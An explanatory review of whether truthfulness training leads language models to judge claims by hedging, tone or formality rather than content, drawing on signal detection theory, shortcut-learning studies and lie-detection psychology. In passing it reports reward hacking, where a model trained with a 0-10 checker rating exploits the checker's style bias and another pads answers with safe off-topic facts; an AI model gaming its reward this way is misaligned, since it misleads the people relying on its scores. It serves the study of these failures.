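# Does truthfulness training teach language models to judge claims by style?

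## What truthfulness training is and what judging by style means

Truthfulness training is any training meant to make a language model state, prefer or accept true claims and reject false ones. Researchers use it because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of human writing and can repeat the myths and propaganda in them as well as the facts. If the false claims in the data used for this training are written in a different style from the true ones, the model may unintentionally be taught to tell them apart by style.

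Style here means how a claim is put, including its hedging, confidence, formality, tone and genre, as distinct from what it says. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment, such as "pretty sure" or "might be wrong". Suppose one person types "pretty sure octopuses have like three hearts? might be wrong tho" and another writes "Anatomical research has conclusively established that the octopus possesses two hearts." Octopuses have three hearts, so the casual claim is true and the formal one is false. A judge that knows the anatomy and relies on content gets both right. If it relied on style instead, it would reject the casual claim, which is a false rejection (a true claim judged false), and accept the formal one, which is a false acceptance (a false claim judged true).

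### Four forms of training

The most direct form of truthfulness training trains a classifier, a model that assigns a label to a claim. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) uses FEVER, a well-known training set of 185,445 human-written claims with labels based on Wikipedia. The classifier in *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) learned from 488,018 examples from five such datasets, with the labels "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". These labels describe how a claim relates to a piece of evidence, so a full system needs a retriever to find the evidence first. Style can affect this step too. According to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), social-media claims use informal language that shares fewer words with the evidence. A casually worded true claim may therefore fail because the retriever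 missed the document that supports it.

A different approach fine-tunes a language model (trains a finished model further) on false claims with corrections attached. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, collected 1,611 fact-checked falsehoods about politics, health and science, each marked as false and paired with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, so the falsehoods made up 5% of the mix. The truthful examples were therefore answers to questions rather than true claims for the model to judge. Raza and colleagues also want the model to learn the patterns of misinformation as well as the particular falsehoods. Their list of patterns includes the "hedged assertion", with "Some experts believe" as an example, but many careful true statements also begin that way. They acknowledge that a model might refuse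 legitimate queries that merely resemble misinformation. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, used a more balanced mix of 249 false notices that the model should decline to act on and 249 genuine ones that it should follow.

Preference training works on pairs of answers. People or another model mark one answer in each pair as better, and training makes that answer more probable. The preferred answer can be false. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of annotators who prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's "largest and most iconic city" and its capital to the bare, correct answer "Canberra". Their method labels every answer as factual or not and swaps the preference in any pair where the false answer was preferred. It then trains the model to put a wider gap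 in probability between the two answers when a true one is preferred to a false one. On the model Qwen2-7B, ordinary preference training raised the rate of answers with noticeable factual errors from 18.2% to 23.8%, which Chaduvula and colleagues attribute to preferences for fluent, confident answers. With their method, the rate was 8.2%.

When a fact-checker ranks the answers in training pairs, the rankings can still correlate with length. The more factual answer tends to be shorter because it leaves out the invented material. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that the model then learns to write much shorter answers, so they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 10% or less. Length was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but fails when that correlation no longer holds.

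Reinforcement learning does without the fixed pairs. The model writes an answer, an automatic fact-checker scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the version that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built, the checker splits an answer into single claims and searches the web for evidence on each. If the evidence supports S claims out of T, then

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · Q

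where Q is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if not, and λ and μ are weights. The first term alone would pay for a single safe fact, so the second pays for detail. The third is there because of cases like one in their early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and went on to a long run of correct facts about immigration law.

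Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a binary reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the documents it retrieved, and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers by the model Qwen3-8B from 61.9% to 37.5%. When they replaced the binary reward with a rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker, the model exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles of answer.

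### Speaker and judge, lie and falsehood

That last result concerns what a model writes. Models can also judge claims that other people make, and a change in how a model writes doesn't necessarily change how it judges, or vice versa. Preference training and reinforcement learning usually act on a model's writing, while classifier training acts on its judgments. Fine-tuning on corrected falsehoods involves both, since the model reads another person's claim and answers it in prose.

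Hedging shows why the model's roles as speaker and judge need separate treatment. The all-or-nothing reward gives full credit for "I don't know", and after training on it Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did attempt rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. So the model expresses doubt more often, and with reason. But these figures cover only its own answers, so they can't establish whether it treats other people's doubt as a sign of falsehood.

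Writing and judging are connected during training, because the model that scores answers is itself a judge. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that learns from verified claims and then supplies part of the reward for the model that writes. If such a reward model favours confident prose, the writing model can learn the same preference. Acting on a claim is different from both writing and judging. Kanaan and colleagues tested five models with false notices that called for harmful actions. When the models had just rated a notice untrustworthy, they still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases.

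A falsehood is any untrue statement, while a lie is a statement the speaker disbelieves, so the two also need to be distinguished. An octopus has three hearts, so someone who sincerely says it has two states a falsehood without lying. Someone who believes it has two but says three to mislead is lying, even though the statement is true. Fact-checking datasets label falsehoods, while much psychological research on deception is about lies, where the speaker has something to hide and the strain of hiding it might affect the wording. People who are sincerely wrong feel no such strain, so a cue that exposes liars may be useless for detecting honest mistakes.

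### Discrimination and response bias

Counting the false claims a model rejects is a poor way to grade its judgment. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of how image-reading models handle claims about location, observes that a model with no ability at all can get a perfect score on the false items by answering "no" to everything. Grading should therefore separate discrimination, which is how well a judge tells true claims from false ones, from response bias, which is its general readiness to accept or reject claims whatever their truth. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) calls these "truth sensitivity" and "acceptance threshold" in people, and notes that either can lead someone to believe a falsehood.

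Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, gives each property a number. Let H be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. The false-rejection rate is then 1 − H and the false-acceptance rate is F. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas:

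d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. The formulas assume that each claim seems more or less plausible to the judge, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that the judge accepts any claim whose plausibility passes a threshold. The distance between the averages for true and false claims is d', and a d' of 0 means the judge cannot tell true from false. The position of the threshold is c, which is negative when the judge leans towards accepting claims and positive when it leans towards rejecting them.

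Now suppose a model judges 100 true claims and 100 false ones before and after training.

| | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| After, if only the threshold moved | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| After, if discrimination improved | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |

Both versions of the trained model reject 84 falsehoods, up from 50 before training. If only the threshold moved, the model also rejects 34 more truths, its d' is unchanged, and its overall accuracy stays at 67%. Both versions would get the same score on a test made up only of false claims.

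The main rejection test in Raza and colleagues reports results only for false claims. Across four models, training raised the average rejection rate on 200 unseen false claims from 45.8% to 76.0%. A model that accepted 90% of true claims before training and 68% afterwards would show the same gain with no change in d', the measure of how well it separates true claims from false ones. There is some evidence that training did more than make the models reject more claims of every kind. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, rose by 12.4 points, and blanket rejection would not obviously produce that.

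When a judge rates claims instead of answering yes or no, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots H against F at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Under the usual assumptions, the first two rows of the table correspond to an AUC of about 0.76 and the last to about 0.92.

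A shift in threshold leaves d' unchanged only if plausibility follows bell curves with the same spread for true and false claims. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. The study examined the models' confidence in their own answers, not their verdicts on other people's claims, but it is a reason to prefer AUC where ratings exist. AUC doesn't measure where the threshold sits, so studies still have to report c as well.

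A threshold can shift without any change in discrimination. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, had 353 students rate true and false tweets before and after playing either Tetris or a game that teaches misinformation techniques. The misinformation game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51, and AUC did not change. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that a reanalysis of all the available data on the game found the same pattern in all but two cases. One study with over 14,000 players found better discrimination, but the gain was small (0.17 standard deviations, against 0.40 for response bias) and the study had no control group.

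Warnings have had more mixed effects on language models. When Kanaan and colleagues put an unrelated message in front of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's threshold rose by 0.28 while its AUC barely moved, from 0.672 to 0.671. A plain warning about misinformation raised the AUC of Gemma-2-27B from 0.755 to 0.816. In an audit, 114 of 150 supposedly misleading items were true and none was verifiably false, so the test behind both results measured how well models separate machine-written stories from official information. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found a similar imbalance in refusals of unsafe requests. Across 13 models, the developer's standing instructions changed the willingness to refuse much more than the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

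### Where style comes in

A judge that goes by style sets a lower threshold for accepting formal, confident claims than for casual, hedged ones. Hubeny and colleagues treat political partisanship similarly, as a lower threshold for claims that suit a person's views than for other claims.

Such a judge can still get a fairly good d'. For example, it might accept 80% of confident claims and 20% of hedged ones, regardless of whether they are true. If 80% of the true claims in a test set and 20% of the false ones are confident, it accepts 68% of the true claims and 32% of the false ones. Its d' is then about 0.94, close to that of the untrained model in the table. If half of the true claims and half of the false ones are confident, its d' drops to zero. A good d' therefore rules out judging by style only if confident claims are equally common among the true and false claims in the test.

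It is easy to confuse whether models respond to style at all with whether truthfulness training increases that response. A model responds to style if its verdict on a claim changes when only the wording does. But a trained model that rates hedged claims lower may have done so before it was trained for truthfulness. To test the effect of training, researchers need to measure the same model before and after, or compare it with a similar model that didn't have the training.

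Using style is reasonable when a judge has no other evidence and the speakers it encounters tend to hedge when they are unsure. People often do hedge for this reason, and unsure people are wrong more often, so the judge should trust "I think the car was blue" a little less than "the car was blue". If the judge has learned octopus anatomy, it can use that knowledge to assess the claim about the octopus, and the wording should then count for little.

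## Why training on labelled falsehoods can teach style instead of truth

A training label marks a claim as true or false without giving the reason. If most of the false claims in a training set are informal, a model can match the labels by checking the facts or by checking the tone. It may learn to use tone because tone is easier to detect. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. They have studied it mostly in image recognition and in tasks that compare two sentences, so the idea that it also occurs in truthfulness training is largely an inference.

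### How a shortcut forms

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape. It had learned to classify the objects by their position. Position and shape both fitted every training picture, so nothing in those pictures favoured shape.

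Truthfulness data can have the same problem, because true and false claims often come from different places. Suppose a developer takes false claims from social media and true ones from an encyclopedia. The source then determines both the label and the style. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this kind of common cause a confounder, and notes that it makes the intended feature and the accidental one statistically indistinguishable to the model. The mix Raza and colleagues used has a similar weakness. It contained no true claims to judge, so "reject every assertion" would fit it about as well as "reject false assertions".

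During training, the model gives each claim a probability of being false, and a loss function penalises the gap between that probability and the label. An optimiser then makes many small changes to the model's weights that lower the penalty. Early on, the quickest gains tend to come from features that the model already represents clearly. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the labels, networks favour the one that was easiest to read out before training began. Words such as "tho" and "might" appear in the text itself, but to check a claim about how many hearts an octopus has, the model has to recall the number.

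As the model learns to rely on style, its loss shrinks on most claims, which leaves less pressure to learn anything else. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the most common loss function for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If style matches 80% of the labels, errors on the other 20% still push the model towards the facts, but almost no pressure remains if style matches every label. Classifiers trained on fake news and reward models trained on preferences can pick up shortcuts in the same way.

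A network may rely more on an easily extracted feature than on a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which they controlled how well each of two features predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. In one setting, the first feature was right 90% of the time, and the second was right 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks relied on the second feature more than the best possible classifier would. This excess reliance was small in linear models, appeared with a single nonlinear layer and grew as networks got deeper. Language models are deep and nonlinear, but they start truthfulness training with much factual knowledge, which may make truth easier to extract than the harder feature was in these experiments.

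In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) took GPT-2, an early language model already trained on text, and trained it further to continue a film review positively if the rating at the start was above 6 out of 10 and negatively otherwise. The word "review" appeared before every high rating, so the model could rely on that word instead of the intended feature, the rating. They then added counterexamples, in which the word appeared before a low rating. The model learned to disregard the word when counterexamples made up 5% of the training set. A task with an easier intended feature needed 1% counterexamples, and the task with the hardest one needed 50%. In that task, the model also began to do badly on examples where the word and the intended feature agreed, possibly because it had learned to write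 negative text whatever the prompt. The equivalent in truthfulness training would be a model that gives every claim the same verdict.

### Giveaways in language-inference data

The best-known textual shortcuts come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. This resembles checking a claim against evidence. To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

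In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, which should have made the task nearly impossible. The classifier was right 67% of the time, against 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more genres, it scored 52% to 54% against 35%. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses often used words like "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, and wrote implied sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

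More capable models, which saw both sentences, also did much better when these habits gave away the answer. The best of the three models Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The second score is far above chance, so the model must have learned something besides these habits.

Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in machine-written hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that language models share some writing habits. A developer who has a model write the false claims and takes the true ones from people could therefore introduce a new difference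 in style between them.

Another shortcut uses word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that relies only on shared words will classify it as if it does. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training set that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. A second shortcut, based on negation, could account for 133 of the 261. Four models trained on this data scored well on its ordinary test set. On new sentences where overlap and two related rules gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. Adding such sentences to the training set reduced the problem.

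Models trained on the same data can also learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"). A developer who trains one model for truthfulness could likewise see it score well on ordinary test claims without knowing which rule it had learned.

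These models are old and small by current standards, but *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports a related fault in models that had been through many rounds of training and alignment. They had learned to associate sentence structures with particular subject areas.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of true and false claims, and that 80% of the false claims are informal but only 20% of the true ones are. The model's factual knowledge, used alone, gives the right verdict 75% of the time, whatever the style of the claim. Style gives the right verdict when an informal claim is false or a formal claim is true. Out of 100 claims:

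| | Knowledge right | Knowledge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Style wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Judging by knowledge and judging by style give different answers on 35 claims. Style gives the correct answer on 20 of them and knowledge on 15, so the best way to combine the two on this data is to follow style every time, which gives 80% accuracy.

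Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their odds. Informality makes a claim 4 times as likely to be false as true (80% against 20%), and a verdict from the model's knowledge is 3 times as likely to be right as wrong (75% against 25%). If a claim is informal but the model's knowledge points to "true", then

odds that the claim is false = 4 × 1/3 = 4/3

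This is a 57% chance of being false, so the best verdict is "false".

In a setting where style no longer predicts truth, following style scores 50%, while knowledge alone would still score 75%. The style rule, which was 5 points more accurate than knowledge on the training data, is now 25 points less accurate. A test set from the same source as the training data would not reveal the problem, because the style rule scores 80% on that too.

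If the model's knowledge is right 90% of the time, its odds of 9 to 1 outweigh those of style. The best rule then follows knowledge and scores 90% in both settings. Style would still affect the model's confidence. When its knowledge points to "true", the model should give a formal claim a 97% chance of being true and an informal one 69%. A developer who accepts only claims rated above 80% would reject the informal one.

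A model has better information about some subjects than others, so the comparison applies claim by claim. With these numbers, style should decide the verdict whenever the model's information about a claim supports less than 80% confidence. The model should therefore rely most on style for claims it has no information about, which researchers can test.

It also affects how much harm the shortcut does. A model could average 75% by knowing half of the claims for certain and guessing at the rest. Its best rule in training is to use knowledge for the first half and style for the second, which scores 90%. If style stops predicting truth, the score falls to 75%, the same as without style, because the model would otherwise have guessed at those claims. It would score below 75% only if the correlation reversed, or if it also went by style on claims it knows. To use style only on claims it doesn't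 know, the model must distinguish them from the ones it does, and the networks Hermann and colleagues trained relied on the easy feature more than they should have.

### When style is good evidence

There is a good case for letting a model use style. In the worked example, a judge who knows nothing about a claim would be right 80% of the time by following its style and 50% of the time by ignoring it. The correlation can also have real causes besides the hedging of unsure speakers. A publisher that pays for careful editing, for example, may also pay for fact-checking. Hermann and colleagues allow for this in their measure of shortcut bias:

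bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best possible classifier

A model that uses the easy feature exactly as much as the evidence warrants has a bias of zero.

Training a model to ignore a useful cue can also lower its accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) took two models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on increasing numbers of cases where a familiar visual cue misleads. The models got better at such cases, including kinds they hadn't been trained on, but worse at ordinary ones.

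Judging claims by style is a mistake when the correlation between style and truth differs from the one in training, or when the model gives style more weight than the correlation justifies. The correlation can differ when a model trained on social media rumours and newspaper articles is used on doctors' hasty notes, or when propagandists learn to write like newspapers. A model can give style too much weight even if the correlation stays the same. For example, if a model assigns a 99% probability to the claim that octopuses have three hearts, and informal wording is four times as common in false claims as in true ones, then informal wording should lower the probability only to 96%, which is still far too high for the model to reject the claim.

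A model that uses style correctly can still treat some speakers unfairly. In the first version of the worked example, the best rule rejects all informal true claims, which are 20% of all true claims, however good the speaker's evidence is.

Unlike most features of style, hedges also change what a sentence claims. The same evidence could refute "the vaccine causes fever" and support "the vaccine may cause fever." *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared features that a model needs to work out the label with features that it doesn't need. In artificial data, the necessary features stayed easy to extract from the model even when they no longer predicted the label, while the unnecessary ones became harder to extract. Balancing hedges across true and false claims should therefore remove a model's reason to treat them as a sign of falsehood, but it probably won't stop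 the model from detecting them.

### How strong the correlation has to be

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce the preferred answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also use the rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics and document question-answering tasks, first at 10% and then at 90%.

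| Pattern in the preferred answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant word (mathematics) | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Irrelevant word (document) | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Irrelevant date (document) | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Answer found late in the text (document) | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
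| Result always from 1 to 5 (mathematics) | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Always "no answer" (document) | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The irrelevant words and dates are the closest of these to style, and they barely changed accuracy. The largest fall in accuracy came from training models to reply "no answer", which teaches content rather than style. But accuracy is a weak test of whether a model has picked up a stylistic cue, since an answer with a needless date can still be correct. The study didn't compare how models treat the same answer with and without the cue. The percentages also measure only how common the cue was. Wherever it was planted, it marked the preferred answer, so the results don't cover a cue that is right only 80% of the time.

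Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, did vary reliability. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run code, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. Their cue was an instruction to put the final answer between tags, which is irrelevant to whether a question needs a search. When the cue appeared only with factual questions, the model learned to search in response to it. Adding the cue to new mathematics problems raised the model's search rate by 21.7 percentage points.

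The effect was 12.1 points when 90% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, and 11.7 points at 80%. At 70% it was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was about 1 to 2 points. On a second set of mathematics problems, the effect also disappeared between 80% and 70%, falling from 8.4 points to zero. In the worked example, 80% of informal claims are false, which would put it just on the side of the threshold where the shortcut appeared. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment varied the reliability of one cue in one model, with a single short training run at each level. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds elsewhere.

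In Yang and colleagues' basic set-up, a model lost no reward for searching needlessly, because it could ignore the results and still answer correctly. When they added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls, the needless searches almost disappeared. Truthfulness training directly penalises judging claims by style, because a model that does so gets the wrong verdict whenever style misleads. It may therefore discourage shortcuts better than the basic set-up did, provided that its data contains enough formal falsehoods and informal truths.

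The model learned the shortcut only for web search, which it learned to use well, and not for running code, where its accuracy on mathematics hardly improved. This need not contradict the prediction that models rely on style most where they know least, because the skill here was using a tool, and a model can learn to reject claims without knowing much about their subject. The meaning of the cue also mattered. Cues that suggest programming raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points when attached to factual questions. A hedge already suggests doubt, so a model might link it to falsehood more readily than it would an arbitrary quirk of punctuation.

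Once a model has learned a shortcut, further training won't necessarily remove it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews in which words such as "ambiance" went with particular ratings. They then trained the models on the models' own answers, using several methods meant to make answers more consistent. Reliance on the shortcut fell in half of the 173 runs, as it would by chance, and the average change under each method was less than 4 points.

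## What research on human lying says about hedging, informality and confidence

Psychologists have compared lies with truthful statements for decades, and their research gives little evidence that hedges, casual wording or a lack of confidence are signs of lying. Some of it suggests that honest people admit to gaps and mistakes more often than liars do. This matters because a model that learns to distrust these styles does less harm if they also go with falsehood outside its training data.

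### What theories predict and what studies find

There are good reasons to expect liars to hedge. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews the main theories. Liars may speak indirectly and avoid committing themselves in case the lie comes out. Inventing a story also takes mental effort, which could lead to simpler sentences and fewer details. But the paper's list of expected signs of lying includes "definitely" and "absolutely" as well as "might" and "maybe", so applying the whole list could give grounds to suspect almost any speaker.

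Most research on cues to lying takes place in laboratories, where researchers ask people, typically students, to lie or tell the truth. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues. Most of the cues had no clear link to lying, and many of the links that did appear were weak. Liars were less forthcoming than truth-tellers, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense. Some signs of tension, such as a higher-pitched voice, don't exist in writing.

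The liars' stories also had fewer "ordinary imperfections", such as correcting oneself or admitting to having forgotten something. This is probably because liars leave out anything that might make them sound unreliable, while honest people don't think to do so. A judge who distrusts corrections like "it was a Tuesday, no, sorry, Wednesday" would therefore tend to reject honest accounts.

A language model receives only text, so studies that count words are more relevant to it. *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies that used software to look for 79 cues in the wording of lies and truths. Liars expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events, and referred less to what they had sensed or thought. They used no more words of uncertainty than truth-tellers, and if anything slightly fewer. The overall effect was small.

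*Linguistic Cues to Deception Assessed by Computer Programs* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of this analysis, shows how small the differences in word use between truths and lies are. It covered 13 studies with 1,143 transcripts. For each kind of word, it reports d, the difference between the averages for truths and lies divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If word use follows a bell curve, d can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen truth contains more of these words than a randomly chosen lie. This chance is the AUC of a judge who relies only on those words.

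| Kind of word | d | Chance that the truth contains more |
|---|---|---|
| Words that draw distinctions ("but", "except", "without") | 0.36 | 60% |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 55% |
| References to oneself | 0.12 | 53% |
| Negative emotion words | −0.11 | 47% |
| Negations | −0.19 | 45% |

The figure for tentative words is weak evidence that truth-tellers hedge more, because it comes from only four studies and just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.071). It is no evidence that liars hedge more. Words that express certainty did not differ significantly between truths and lies, so this result is no reason to trust a confident speaker. The largest difference in the table is for words that people use to qualify what they say, which were more common in truths.

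Even these small effects may be overestimates. A study with few participants can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large difference, and journals prefer to publish significant results, so the average of the published studies overstates the real difference. *Lessons From Pinocchio* used simulations to argue that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many published effects.

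### Why the same cue can point both ways

An average can also hide differences between situations. In the 2015 analysis of word use, the moderators (conditions that change the size or direction of an effect) included the type of event people described, whether it was pleasant, how involved they were in it, how intensely they interacted with the other person and how motivated they were. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues were more pronounced when liars had a strong reason to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake and not just money. Cues were also stronger when people lied about something they had done wrong. This makes sense because a person who denies a theft has more to fear than a student who describes an imaginary holiday.

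A cue to lying in one culture can be a cue to honesty in another. In the studies that Velutharambath and colleagues review, liars from individualistic cultures use "I" and "me" less than truth-tellers do, but liars from collectivistic cultures use them more. People speaking a second language tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts even when they tell the truth, and lies are expected to have the same features. A model that learned this pattern from native speakers could reject true statements by second-language speakers.

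A cue can therefore predict lying in the training data and still be a shortcut. For example, a model trained on testimony by people accused of crimes might learn that liars avoid "I". That cue might fail on product reviews even if every training label was correct.

### How well people detect lies

People do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people, without special training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages that lasted just under a minute each. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%.

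Judges recognised 61% of the truths but only about 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. In signal detection terms, they accepted 61% of truths (H) and 52% of lies (F), which gives a d' of about 0.23 (very little discrimination) and a c of about −0.17 (a mild bias towards acceptance). This is a rough calculation, since it treats averages from many studies as if they described one judge.

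In studies where judges caught more lies, they usually also rejected more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the judges' threshold for calling a statement a lie varied much more across studies than their ability to tell lies from truths.

People may misjudge honesty partly because they look for the wrong signs. According to Bond and DePaulo, people all over the world picture liars as tormented by guilt and fear, so they expect them to fidget, avoid eye contact and struggle to speak. Most everyday lies cause no such torment. But an honest person with a lot to lose may be visibly anxious about being believed, and Bond and DePaulo found that people appear more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. The stereotype therefore leads people to disbelieve honest speakers when the stakes are high.

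Language models learn from text in which people describe and act on this stereotype, so they could pick it up without any truthfulness training. This is an inference, because these studies tested only people. Most of the judges watched or listened to the speaker, so the results are better evidence about demeanour than about hedges in writing.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) sets out two explanations for poor lie detection. People may rely on false beliefs about how liars behave, and would do better with more accurate cues. Or liars and truth-tellers may behave so similarly that no set of cues would help much. A machine learning classifier can help distinguish these explanations, at least for written text, because it learns which combination of words best separates lies from truths in its training data instead of relying on stereotypes. If it also fails on new texts, the wording of lies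 and truths probably differs too little to be of much use.

### A test that separates lies from factual errors

Classifiers had done well on several collections of written lies, but Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were picking up quirks of how researchers had collected the texts. They built DeFaBel, a collection in which the label depends on whether writers believe what they write, not on whether it is true. If someone who thinks the Earth is flat and someone who thinks it is round both argue that it is flat, DeFaBel labels the first text honest and the second deceptive, although both are wrong.

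The topics were 30 factual questions people disagree about, adapted from TruthfulQA, such as whether camels store water in their humps. For the first German version, participants argued for a statement the researchers gave them, then reported whether they believed it. This produced 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive. But people who argue for something may come to believe it, which would make some of the labels wrong.

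Velutharambath and colleagues therefore changed the procedure for a second German version and an English one. Participants looked at ten statements, picked the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum. The German version has 968 texts and the English one has 804. Half the texts in each version are deceptive.

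Velutharambath and colleagues then measured the traditional cues in every text, including length, emotional words, self-references, variety of vocabulary and reading difficulty. None correlated with deception to a statistically significant degree in any of the three versions. Reading difficulty is the closest of these measures to formality, so the result is also indirect evidence against the idea that liars write less formally.

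The same analysis of four older English collections did find some statistically significant cues, but they were weak and inconsistent. A score for how "authentic" the language seems was associated with honesty in two collections of opinions, but with deception in a collection of factual statements and another of personal plans. Theory links a varied vocabulary to honesty, but it was associated with deception in three of the four collections.

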